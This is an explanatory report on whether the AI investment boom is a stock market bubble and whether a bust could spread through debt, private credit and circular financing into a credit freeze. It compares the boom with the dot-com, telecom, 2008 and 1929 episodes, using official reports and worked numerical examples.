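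Krugman prefers to divide the total value of American shares by the country's economic output, which requires no profit forecast. At the end of September this ratio was well above its dot-com peak, and AI companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. The ratio also has problems, because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad, which American output doesn't include, and profits are a larger share of the economy than they were in 2000. Krugman accepts that AI could raise profits further. His main doubt is whether today's leading AI companies will earn those profits, since they face growing competition, including from Chinese models that do most of the same work for far less money.

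If he is right, AI could succeed as a technology while AI companies' shares lose most of their value. Airlines and television manufacturers changed the world without making most of their investors rich, because competition passed the benefits on to customers.

### Why profits may support them

Although Authers worries about debt, he accepts that AI shares are less inflated than dot-com shares were. He writes in Advisor Perspectives that AI shares have risen only because profits at chipmakers and similar companies have "already gone to the moon", and that the shares don't look particularly expensive if those profits last.

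The ratios for technology shares support him. The bank Citi (2026) reports that the forward P/E of technology companies in the S&P 500 peaked near 62 in the dot-com bubble, but has averaged about 38 during the AI boom and had recently been falling. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) found on 20 November that forward ratios were "way down", especially for the Magnificent Seven, though the market's CAPE was still very high. Yardeni, who calls this an "earnings-led bull market", stuck to his forecast that the S&P 500 would end the year at 7,900. The index would have to gain about 8% from its 4 December level in under four weeks to reach that.

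Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, wrote a post in mid-November about how far stocks could fall. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, summarizes its conclusions that share prices are not obviously detached from reality and that, if they do fall, a drop as large as the dot-com crash is unlikely. But in a conversation Krugman (2026) published the same week in *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said that he takes different sides of the argument on different days. He thinks the case for a bubble is that customers can switch between AI models with almost no effort, and that many will soon be happy with an older, cheaper one.

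Furman has two reasons for not calling AI a bubble. In April 2017, he decided that Tesla was a bubble because it had become more valuable than Ford or General Motors while making a tiny fraction as many cars. Its shares have since risen about 2,000%, so even a collapse would not prove him right. He also thinks that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a very high price. Suppose an AI company has a 95% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion. On average it is worth $1.95 trillion, so paying that much isn't foolish, even though the investor has a 95% chance of losing almost half the money.

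This argument is no help to lenders, who get the same interest whether the company ends up worth $1 trillion or $20 trillion.

The profits may not last. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reported that analysts expected the S&P 500 to earn $427.70 per share in 2027, according to FactSet data from 4 December. At that day's closing price, the index traded at about 17 times those earnings. But analysts tend to be too optimistic a year ahead. If profits come in 15% below their estimate, the ratio rises to 20, above its ten-year average.

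Investors can also buy government bonds instead of shares. At a price of 17 times earnings, companies earn about 5.9% a year on what investors pay for their shares. The American government was paying 5.0% on ten-year bonds at the time, so shareholders were getting less than one percentage point extra for taking much more risk. Profits can grow, though, unlike bond interest. The comparison was worse for shares at the dot-com peak, when the S&P 500 earned about 4% and the government paid more than 6%.

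A more serious problem is that much of the profit comes from the building boom itself. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $50 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $15 billion to make. Nvidia immediately reports a $35 billion profit. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over five years, so its profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year. Together, the two companies report an extra $25 billion in profit, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. If the hyperscaler buys no more the next year, Nvidia's $35 billion profit disappears, but the hyperscaler still has the $10 billion annual cost. A low forward P/E for Nvidia is therefore reassuring only if its customers can keep spending, which depends on their cash and their lenders.

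Economists also disagree about how much a fall in share prices would hurt everyone else. The BIS warns that a fall could do more damage than in the past, because American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dot-com years and American shares make up about 64% of a leading world index. Furman expects a fairly small effect on spending. He found that households hadn't increased their spending much as the market rose, so they have less reason to cut back if it falls.

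### The debt bust inside the dot-com crash

Authers treats the dot-com era as a bubble that mainly hurt shareholders. Citi describes 1999 as a "debt financed overbuild" and considers AI safer because companies are paying for most of it themselves. They disagree because there were two booms, one in internet shares and the other in telecom networks, which Investor.fm presents as parallel and connected.

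The telecom boom began after Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996. New companies rushed to lay fiber-optic cable, and many believed a claim, which WorldCom helped to spread, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that traffic was roughly doubling each year, so a company that built for the higher figure had about six times as much capacity as it needed after a year. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each strand. By 2002, most estimates put the share of fiber in use below 5%, and prices for network capacity had collapsed.

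Much of the money was borrowed. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that telecom companies around the world had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. Equipment makers also lent to their customers. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless network company that bought Lucent's equipment and went bankrupt in April 2001.

Lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, failed in January 2002 owing about $12 billion, and WorldCom failed in July owing $41 billion. That year, American companies defaulted on nearly 13% of all junk bonds (those rated below investment grade), and telecom companies were the largest group of defaulters. The defaulted bonds were worth about 25 cents on the dollar on average. Most WorldCom bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.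 A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, although its network had cost more than $10 billion to build.

WorldCom also shows how P/E ratios can mislead. The company had recorded billions of dollars of everyday running costs as capital expenditure, which made its profits look much higher than they were. Even a careful investor would have calculated the P/E ratio from false profits. Free cash flow was harder to disguise, because it subtracts both running costs and capital expenditure.

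No banking crisis followed, mainly because banks held only part of the debt. Insurers, pension funds and mutual funds had bought most of the bonds. Their losses were painful, but few had to sell everything at once, because insurers and pension funds in particular don't have to return their customers' money at short notice. Banks had shared out their largest loans among themselves and used default swaps to pass some of the risk to others. They also made good money elsewhere, since house prices were rising and most families kept paying their mortgages. American banks earned record profits in 2002 and only 11 failed, compared with 140 in 2009.

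Greenspan gave much of the credit to default swaps and similar contracts, which he thought had spread the losses widely. Six years later, AIG needed a rescue because it had sold far too many of them. The banks were therefore protected in 2002 partly because these contracts were still fairly new and the losses were small compared with the later ones on housing.

He also noticed that lenders had felt safe because they believed telecom companies could always repay their debts by selling more of their highly valued shares. When the shares crashed, the companies lost that option just as they needed it. Lenders had in effect relied on share prices as collateral, so the share bubble helped to cause the debt bubble. The same could happen to AI companies that expect to repay loans by selling shares, and after the autumn's falls they would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

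### A cheap share and a strained borrower

A company can look reasonably priced to shareholders but worrying to lenders. Suppose its shares are worth $1 trillion and it earns $50 billion this year, which gives it an unremarkable P/E of 20. Its operating cash flow is $80 billion, because its profit is what remains after a $30 billion charge this year for equipment it paid for earlier. But it spends $100 billion on new data centers, so its free cash flow is minus $20 billion. If it has no savings, it needs to borrow $20 billion this year and, if nothing changes, another $20 billion next year.

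Authers' own examples are similar. Alphabet reported excellent results in July but had a cash shortfall of about $6 billion for the quarter, and Meta's free cash flow fell 90%. Neither company was close to default. The invented company isn't either, because it can stop borrowing by cutting its spending to $80 billion. Its suppliers would then lose $20 billion in sales, and a supplier with large debts might be in serious trouble.

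The opposite can happen too. If a company with no debt trades at 60 times its earnings and investors decide to pay only 20 times, its shareholders lose two-thirds of their money, but no lender loses anything.

| | Judging by share prices | Judging by credit |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Price compared with past or expected profits | Cash compared with payments due, and the cost of borrowing |
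| What could start a fall | Disappointing profits, higher interest rates or cheaper competitors | Debt that a company can't refinance, a tenant that stops paying rent, or lenders who pull back |
| Who loses first | Shareholders, including households with pensions and index funds | Shareholders in the weakest borrowers, then lenders without collateral |
| What it can miss | Debts that fall due before the profits arrive, and suppliers' dependence on borrowed money | Large losses on overpriced shares in companies that can easily repay their debts |

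Stock market falls and credit trouble often happen together. The BIS compared monthly changes in the S&P 500 with changes in the extra interest that American companies pay on their bonds, from January 1997 to May 2026. When shares fell, that extra interest tended to rise, especially for junk-rated companies. Very large moves in both at once were rare. The two that stand out were in October 2008 and in March 2020, when the pandemic began.

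## The case that an AI bust could freeze lending

Vitaliy Katsenelson, a fund manager whom Authers quotes, is more worried than Authers. In an essay for Investor.fm, he argues that the AI boom combines the overbuilding of 1999 with the financing of 2008. He thinks AI losses will probably spread to the financial system because the connections that would spread them already exist.

AI companies have to order data centers before they know how many customers they will have. Katsenelson cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Amodei was describing a risk he wanted to avoid, but Katsenelson believes competitors are less careful. They all want the same chips, generators and construction workers at once, so they overpay. Like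 Krugman, Katsenelson points to cheaper rivals. He expects AI prices to collapse as fiber-optic prices did, and bankruptcies to follow.

The parallel with 2008 is that pension funds, insurers and private investors would bear the losses. Much of the money comes through special purpose vehicles, and Wall Street sells these investors stakes in them. Katsenelson doesn't say how much of this debt they hold, and he admits that nobody knows what will happen. He has spread his own portfolio over about 30 stocks instead of 20 to 25, and he limits his investment in financial companies.

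### From overbuilding to a credit freeze

The BIS made the argument in more detail in its June report. It begins with the race among hyperscalers, the five largest of which planned to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. Like Shvets, the BIS thinks the hyperscalers may spend too much because they expect only a few companies to dominate the market.

A standard model of such contests shows why more competitors can make the outcome worse. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of total spending. If one company spends x billion dollars and its rivals together spend Y, its profit in billions is

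1,000 × x / (x + Y) − x.

When each of the five companies chooses its best response to the others, it spends $160 billion and expects a profit of $40 billion, which brings total spending to $800 billion. If the market turns out to be worth half as much as expected, each company takes in $100 billion and loses $60 billion. With only two companies, each would spend $250 billion, or $500 billion in total, and both would break even if the market were worth half as much.

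The BIS uses a more elaborate model, in which companies also borrow and own stakes in each other. In its bad scenario, AI turns out half as productive as expected, investors withdraw some of their money, and the industry as a whole can lose money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates that companies are investing about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much if demand responds less to price. In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts, because AI hardware has few other uses, so companies have to sell it cheaply when they need cash. The model shows how a bust could happen, but these figures don't measure how likely one is.

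The next step is a sudden withdrawal of money. If a hyperscaler cancels its next data center, the companies that expected to build and equip it may have no other customer of that size. A contractor could go bankrupt even if Alphabet never missed a payment. The BIS is especially concerned about engineering and construction firms, which have weak finances.

Lenders would then reassess other borrowers. Suppose a company owes $60 billion and investors think it is worth $100 billion. Its value could fall by 40% before it owed more than it was worth. If investors lower their estimate to $75 billion, its value could fall by only another 20% before reaching that point. Lenders will want more interest to cover the higher risk of default, even though the company has paid every bill on time.

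An AI bust can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate that borrowing for AI and other advanced computing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, compared with less than 6% in 2023. If those bonds fall in value and savers pull out of bond funds, the fund managers have to sell something, and they may sell a food company's bonds because buyers still want them. The food company then has to offer more interest on its next bond and may decide not to build a new factory.

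In a credit freeze, even sound companies struggle to borrow. The BIS writes that a repricing of risk could be disruptive by "triggering a corporate credit freeze". It cites the Great Financial Crisis and the March 2020 dash for cash as precedents.

The crises of March 2020 and 2008 ended very differently. In March 2020, investors suddenly wanted cash and sold almost everything else, including government bonds. The Federal Reserve promised on 23 March to buy corporate bonds, and large companies could borrow again within days, before it had bought any. In 2008, banks had lost so much money that lending took years to recover. The BIS doesn't say which crisis an AI bust would resemble more.

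The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) compared the possible damage in its headline with 2008, the worse of the two episodes, and left out March 2020. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, was more careful and noted that the BIS had stopped short of calling AI a bubble. Still, the BIS's warning was stronger than in January, when Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in a BIS bulletin that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate".

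The quick rescue of 2020 might also be harder to repeat. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that governments and central banks have much less room to help than in the past, because public debt is high and inflation is picking up again. In 2020, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to almost zero without worrying about inflation.

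### Suppliers that fund their customers

The BIS thinks AI companies' investments in each other make a bust more dangerous. In this *circular financing*, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. The customers are often labs that develop AI models or *neoclouds*, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out chips.

A deal between the chipmaker AMD and OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, shows how this can work. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell them to pay for a large part of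 the chips.

The money would in effect come from AMD's other shareholders, who would own a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI grows more slowly than planned, it needs fewer chips, and AMD's shares will probably fall. OpenAI then earns fewer shares, each worth less, just when it most needs the cash.

This deal mainly exposes shareholders, but Katsenelson's example is more worrying for lenders. He writes that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of leases and debt for an OpenAI data center campus in Ohio, and to help finance up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. Lenders wanted the guarantee because OpenAI had no investment-grade rating. The guarantee would protect them well if OpenAI lost its customers to another lab that also used Nvidia chips. But if demand for AI collapsed everywhere, Nvidia would have to pay OpenAI's debts while its own sales were falling.

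Vamvakidis and Wu looked at 14 circular deals since 2023. The deals provided about $950 billion of financing, $650 billion of it debt, and in return the customers promised the suppliers $1.4 trillion of future revenue. That is about 68 cents of financing for every dollar of expected sales. If the customers run into trouble, the suppliers lose the expected sales and part of their investment, and the debt behind the deals becomes riskier.

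Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. Carmakers routinely do so, but they spread their loans over millions of drivers, while AI suppliers depend on a handful of labs. *The AI investment race* finds that one company's failure can spread to others through these links, especially when a few companies are at the center of the network.

The BIS adds that companies disclose little about these deals, so they might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Suppose a company borrows $8 million from each of two lenders and offers both the same $10 million worth of chips as security. Each lender thinks it could get all its money back in a default, but the chips would cover only $10 million of the $16 million owed. The BIS presents this as a risk and gives no example of a company that has done it.

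### Private credit, insurers and banks

Banks can be exposed to AI without owning AI bonds, because they also lend to private credit funds that lend to AI companies. The BIS found that direct lending funds, the main type of private credit fund, had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

That figure includes loans to software companies, some of which could lose their business if AI gets very good. The funds could therefore lose money whether AI succeeds or fails. Many software companies also borrow from several funds, so one default could hurt all of their lenders.

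Even heavy losses on these loans would not necessarily ruin a fund. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of loans, 15% of them to AI and IT companies. If half of those loans default and the fund recovers 40% of the money, it loses $450 million, or 4.5% of its portfolio.

The danger is greater if the fund has borrowed from banks. Suppose banks have lent it $4 billion, on condition that it never owes more than 40% of the value of its loans. After the loss, its loans are worth $9.55 billion, so it may owe at most $3.82 billion and has to repay $180 million. If the banks become nervous and lower the limit to 30%, it has to repay more than $1.1 billion in total. No bank has lost anything, because the fund's own investors absorb the first losses. But the fund has to sell loans or stop making new ones, and if many funds do the same, the smaller companies that depend on them may not be able to borrow at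 all.

Funds could face other demands for cash at the same time. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that many have promised to lend more whenever their borrowers ask, and borrowers tend to ask when times are hard. The BIS adds that some funds open to ordinary savers had already sold assets to pay investors who wanted to leave, although their contracts didn't require it.

Private credit could also slow a panic, because most funds can refuse to return investors' money at short notice. But Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, thinks a correction could happen much faster than in earlier banking crises, because hedge funds and private credit provide so much of the money and face less regulation than banks. His argument applies more clearly to hedge funds, which often borrow for short periods and have to sell assets when lenders want their money back.

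EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit and utilities involved in AI financing. Much of that exposure is to companies that can easily repay. If the banks lost 10% of it, they would lose about $100 billion, less than half of the roughly $268 billion that American banks earned in 2024. But the losses might fall mostly on a few banks, and lenders often cut back on lending well before they lose that much.

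Katsenelson also worries about life insurers, many of which private equity firms have bought and invested heavily in private credit. He cites *Private Credit's State Backstop*, a paper by Pranjal Drall and Andrew Granato about who pays when such an insurer fails. Other insurers have to cover the shortfall, but in most states they can subtract what they pay from their taxes, so taxpayers bear about 86% of it through lost state revenue.

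This protection makes a panic less likely, because most customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their savings. It also gives healthy insurers less reason to object when a competitor takes big risks. The paper is about private credit in general, and Katsenelson doesn't say how much AI debt the insurers own. The stronger reason to expect a freeze is that insurers and pension funds increasingly rely on the same asset managers and might all sell at once, as Vamvakidis and Wu note.

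### The Levy Institute's comparisons with 2008 and 1929

Some economists think AI companies are repeating the practices that led to the 2008 crisis. Two papers from the Levy Economics Institute of Bard College draw on the work of Hyman Minsky, who argued that long periods of calm encourage people to borrow and lend too much.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in February, Wray (2026) lists similarities between the AI boom and the 2008 credit bubble. Companies keep debts off their balance sheets, banks bundle risky loans into bonds for pension funds and university endowments, and speculators use default swaps to bet on failure. Wray cites a New York Times count of $13.3 billion in bonds backed by data centers in 2025, 55% more than the year before. He stresses that none of this proves fraud, which often comes to light only after a crash.

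The practices are similar, but the scale is much smaller. In 2006, Wall Street issued more than $1 trillion of mortgage bonds without government backing, roughly 80 times as much as the data center bonds Wray mentions. Most AI companies borrow more simply, through ordinary bonds and loans. Wray also writes that AI companies, except for giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, have no clear source of revenue to pay their debts, but even OpenAI has substantial revenue.

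In July, Nersisyan and Wray (2026), in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, discussed the investment trusts that Wall Street created in the late 1920s, before the 1929 crash. These companies mainly owned shares and bonds, often those of other trusts. In early 1929, promoters launched about one a day. The trusts pushed up each other's share prices as the market rose, and when it fell they spent their money trying to support those prices. By 1932 most were nearly worthless.

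Nersisyan and Wray see the same pattern when a big technology company pays for its stake in an AI startup with credit for its own cloud services. The startup can claim a higher value because a famous company has invested, and the investor can count the startup's use of the cloud as revenue. Nersisyan and Wray expect a similar collapse once investors start to sell, as falling prices make debts harder to repay. But the trusts had hardly any income beyond their investment returns, while AI labs have paying customers. The comparison fits best when a lab relies on its suppliers' money to buy from them.

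### What central banks and the IMF warned of in the autumn

Several official reports in the autumn of 2026 discussed AI debt, but they counted it in different ways.

| Institution | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Public debt for advanced computing that companies still owed in October | More than $1.1 trillion |
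| Federal Reserve | Future leases and guarantees for data centers | About $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | AI debt issued in 2026, as of about 1 October | About $450 billion |
| Bank of England | AI-related bonds from hyperscalers, forecast for all of 2026 | More than $305 billion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | Just over $4 trillion |

The largest figures consist mostly of future commitments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' debt. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that the Bank's total is not an estimate of losses.

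Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary just as much. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate of 8% of investment-grade bonds, while the Federal Reserve's is 31%. The Bank counts only hyperscalers and measures their share against all investment-grade companies. The Federal Reserve counts more AI borrowers and excludes financial companies from the total.

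The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve were both worried about how AI financing might spread losses. Faisal quotes the Bank of England calling the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warns that the boom could bring market shocks. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found that chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral. If chip prices fell, the chipmakers would have to cover the difference. The Federal Reserve concluded that the chipmakers might have much more to lose in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

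In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of respondents named AI as an important risk to American financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, according to 赵 (2026), in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*. The figure was 50% in May. Respondents' concerns also included high share prices and cyberattacks that use AI, so the survey is limited evidence about AI debt in particular. Furman finds lenders' worry reassuring because worried lenders are likely to be more careful.

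None of these institutions predicted a banking collapse. The Federal Reserve judged American banks to be sound, with capital close to record levels, but found that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since its data began in 2013. The IMF tested how banks worldwide would cope with a severe downturn. Most would stay above the minimum capital regulators require, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below it, up from 18% a year earlier. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports the IMF's view that a fall in AI investment need not threaten the financial system by itself, but could damage the supply of credit if heavy borrowing and other weaknesses made it worse.

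The IMF recommends that regulators make banks hold more capital against lending to AI companies and private credit funds, and limit how much each bank can lend to them. To set such limits well, regulators need to know who owes what to whom. The Federal Reserve says private deals make even the total amount of AI debt hard to measure.

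## The case that investors would lose money without a financial crisis

Jason Furman shares many of the central banks' worries about AI debt. In his post of 28 November, he writes that if the boom is hiding a big problem, he would expect it to show up in the financial system. He admits that he can't model this danger the way he modeled a fall in investment or share prices. Even so, he thinks an AI bust would probably cost investors a lot of money without causing a financial crisis like the one in 2008.

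Authers starts with 2006, when many people already thought house prices were too high. Investors, rating agencies and regulators worried much less about the securities that banks had built out of mortgages, which had the top credit rating, AAA. He believes that without those securities, falling house prices would have caused a nasty drop in homebuilding but no financial crisis. He thinks AI data centers are more like the houses than the securities.

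### How mortgage losses became a crisis

A rating agency gives AAA to debt on which it expects almost no losses. Banks got this rating for bonds backed by risky mortgages by dividing the claims on a pool of loans into layers, with the lower layers taking losses first. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages and the lower layers are worth $20 million. Investors in the top $80 million lose nothing unless the pool loses more than 20%. If lenders recover half their money after a default, more than 40% of the mortgages would have to default for that to happen.

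Many mortgages are very unlikely to default at once if homeowners default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce. But many homeowners in the credit bubble could repay only if house prices kept rising. Suppose ten loans each have a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that three or more loans fail is only about 1%. If all ten depend on the same thing, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together.

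Financial firms then borrowed overnight against the AAA bonds through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a typical repo, a firm might hand over $100 of bonds for $97 in cash, then pay the money back the next day and borrow again. It needed only $3 of its own money for every $100 of bonds, so its bonds were worth about 33 times its capital. The lender felt safe because it held AAA bonds and could get its cash back within a day.

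Once lenders began to doubt the bonds, they might lend only $90 against the same collateral. The firm then had to find another $7 by the next day, more than twice what it had put in. The quickest way was to sell bonds, which pushed down their price. That reduced the value of other firms' collateral, so they had to sell too.

The investment bank Bear Stearns went through this in March 2008. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Bear had ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Its cash reserves fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days. JPMorgan agreed to buy it that weekend, with help from the Federal Reserve.

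Many of the AAA bonds turned out to be fairly safe. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that those made directly from American home loans without government backing had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Bonds made by repackaging other mortgage bonds did far worse. Even a 2.3% loss would wipe out about three-quarters of the capital of a firm with assets worth 33 times its capital, and the firm might have to sell long before anyone knew how small the loss would be.

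### The same loss with less borrowing

Furman says the firms that held the risky assets before 2008 were leveraged 30 to 40 times or more. He compares them with business development companies (BDCs), investment companies such as Ares Capital and Blackstone Private Credit Fund that make many of private credit's loans. BDCs have about one dollar of debt for every dollar their investors have put in.

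Suppose a firm and a fund each hold $30 billion of loans. The firm borrowed $29 billion and put in $1 billion of its own, so its leverage is 30 to 1. The fund borrowed $15 billion and raised the other $15 billion from its investors.

| | Firm levered 30 to 1 | Fund with one dollar of debt per dollar of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Own money after a 2% fall in the loans' value | $0.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
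| Loans it must then sell to return to its original leverage | $17.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Own money after a 4% fall | None, and it owes $0.2 billion more than it has | $13.8 billion |
| Fall that wipes out its own money | 3.3% | 50% |

The firm and the fund each lose $1.2 billion when the loans lose 4% of their value. This makes the firm insolvent, while the fund's investors lose 8% of their money and its lenders lose nothing. A 2% fall shows how leverage spreads losses to others, because the firm then has to sell more than half of its remaining loans to get back to its original leverage, while the fund has to sell only about 2%.

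American law also limits a BDC's debt to roughly two dollars for each dollar of equity. At that limit, the fund's loans would have to lose a third of their value to wipe out its investors' equity.

### What has changed since 2007

Furman compares the financial system of mid-2007 with today's on many measures. He finds that business debt and share valuations are higher now, but he thinks the most important measures are far better.

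| | Around the 2008 crisis | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household debt as a share of economic output | About 98% at the 2008 peak | 66% |
| Share of household income spent on debt payments | 16% | 11% |
| Assets of the firms holding risky loans, relative to their own money | 30 to 40 times or more | About twice, for BDCs |
| How those firms paid for long-term loans | Largely with overnight borrowing | With debts that last nearly as long as the loans |

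He also thinks banks are much stronger, because regulators have become stricter and bankers remember 2008. The Federal Reserve's November report supports him, since it found that bank capital is close to a record. But according to 樊's summary, the report also found that banks still have large losses on fixed-rate assets, such as bonds bought when interest rates were lower. Those losses would grow if long-term rates rose further.

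Household debt matters because families who owe too much cut their spending when asset prices fall, as Jordà and colleagues found for housing bubbles. A year ago, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) found that borrowers with strong credit histories owed most of the debt and that homeowners had plenty of home equity. More households have missed payments since the pandemic, but Furman thinks this is a return to normal from unusually low levels. But the Federal Reserve found in November that late payments on car loans were still well above their historical median.

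Furman's point about maturities also has support. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies last 4.7 years on average, and that most private credit funds lock up investors' money for four to eight years. A fund that makes a five-year loan with money it can keep for six years doesn't have to sell the loan when investors become frightened.

Some AI debt lasts much longer. Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit*, another BIS bulletin, that companies are paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals. One example is Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana. According to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), the private credit company Blue Owl owns 80% of it and Meta the rest, and it is financed with bonds that last about 24 years. The article presents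 the deal as a sign that the industry has forgotten a lesson of 2008, because the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet. But the bondholders can't demand their money back at short notice, as Bear Stearns' lenders could. They may lose money if the data center loses its value, but they would have years to deal with it.

### Why nervous lenders may be safer

Many people are nervous about circular financing, loosely regulated lenders and off-balance-sheet debts, and Furman finds that nervousness the most reassuring thing about the boom. In his view, the danger comes when people plan around something they think is completely safe and it turns out not to be. His examples include AAA bonds, money market funds and bank deposits.

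The last two have also failed people. In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a large American money market fund, had to value its shares at 97 cents instead of the usual dollar because it had lent to Lehman Brothers. Investors pulled money out of similar funds within days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day after the bank sold safe government-backed bonds at a loss. Nobody had charged extra for these risks because hardly anyone thought they existed.

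Investors do charge the weakest AI companies more to borrow. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a neocloud, yielded about 15% in late November, and default insurance on its debt and Oracle's had become expensive. Even the venture behind Hyperion had to pay 2.25 percentage points more than the American government, or about $600 million extra a year on $27 billion of debt.

The extra interest compensates lenders in advance for some defaults. In the earlier example of a one-year loan at 6%, with only $40 recovered after a default, the lender could accept a default risk of up to about 3%. At 15% interest, the limit rises to almost 15%. Furman therefore considers such loans closer to shares than to the old mortgage securities. Investors in these loans expect some to fail, so a default is less likely to shock them into selling everything else.

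This view is similar to the one at the end of Authers' column, where he calls it "healthy" that credit investors now restrain the boom. Authers and Furman both trust frightened lenders more than confident ones, but for somewhat different reasons. Authers hopes that lenders will slow the spending. Furman's argument could hold even if the spending continued and much of it were wasted, provided the investors who lose money can afford the losses and have little debt of their own.

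### How big the danger looked in early 2026

Others had found the risks manageable before Furman. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, told an audience at Georgetown University that AI funding did not mirror the systemic risk behind the Great Recession (Treasury Today, 2025). In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate".

They based this partly on the boom's size. It was about 1% of American output, roughly as large as the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half as large as the 1990s rise in technology investment. The shale boom is a useful precedent for Furman. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, more than 100 North American oil and gas producers went bankrupt in two years. Their lenders and shareholders lost heavily, but there was no financial crisis.

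The 1% figure included only data centers and factories for computer hardware, in mid-2025. Total investment in information technology, including software, had reached 5% of output, above its dot-com peak. The boom has also grown quickly since then. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found in November that the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

Private credit's exposure also looked modest in January. AI-related companies owed the funds just over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit loans. The average fund had about 5% of its loans in AI, but only about a fifth of funds had lent to AI companies. If the average includes the funds with no AI loans, the others had about a quarter of their money in AI. If one of those funds had borrowed a dollar for every dollar its investors put in, half of its AI loans defaulted, and it recovered 40% of the defaulted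 amount, it would lose 7.5% of its assets and 15% of its investors' money, but it could still repay its lenders.

In April, the economist Samuel Hanson of Harvard Business School looked at American credit as a whole in *“Overheating” in Kredit Markets* (Hanson 2026), a set of slides for a Federal Reserve Bank of New York symposium on the "K-shaped economy" (hence "Kredit"). He concluded that the risk of a truly systemic crisis "seems remote", while the risk of ordinary trouble in credit markets was rising.

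He drew on a study he wrote with three colleagues, which covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They looked for times when credit and asset prices had both grown unusually fast over three years. For businesses, this meant debt relative to the economy had grown faster than in 80% of cases and share prices faster than in two-thirds. When both conditions held, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with 7% normally. The same was true of household debt and house prices.

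By April, American share prices had risen quickly, but total credit had not. The Federal Reserve found in November that business debt was still slowly falling relative to the economy, so the warning had probably not appeared by then either. This supports Furman's argument but is not conclusive, because 18 of the 50 crises in the data came without the warning. The measure also counts debt but not the leases and guarantees that big technology companies increasingly use.

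### Whether lenders are charging enough

If lenders are nervous about AI, they should charge AI-related companies more, but in January most did not. Private lenders charged these companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, only 0.1 points more than other companies paid. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the difference was still not statistically significant after they accounted for the loans' size and length and the borrowers' age and location.

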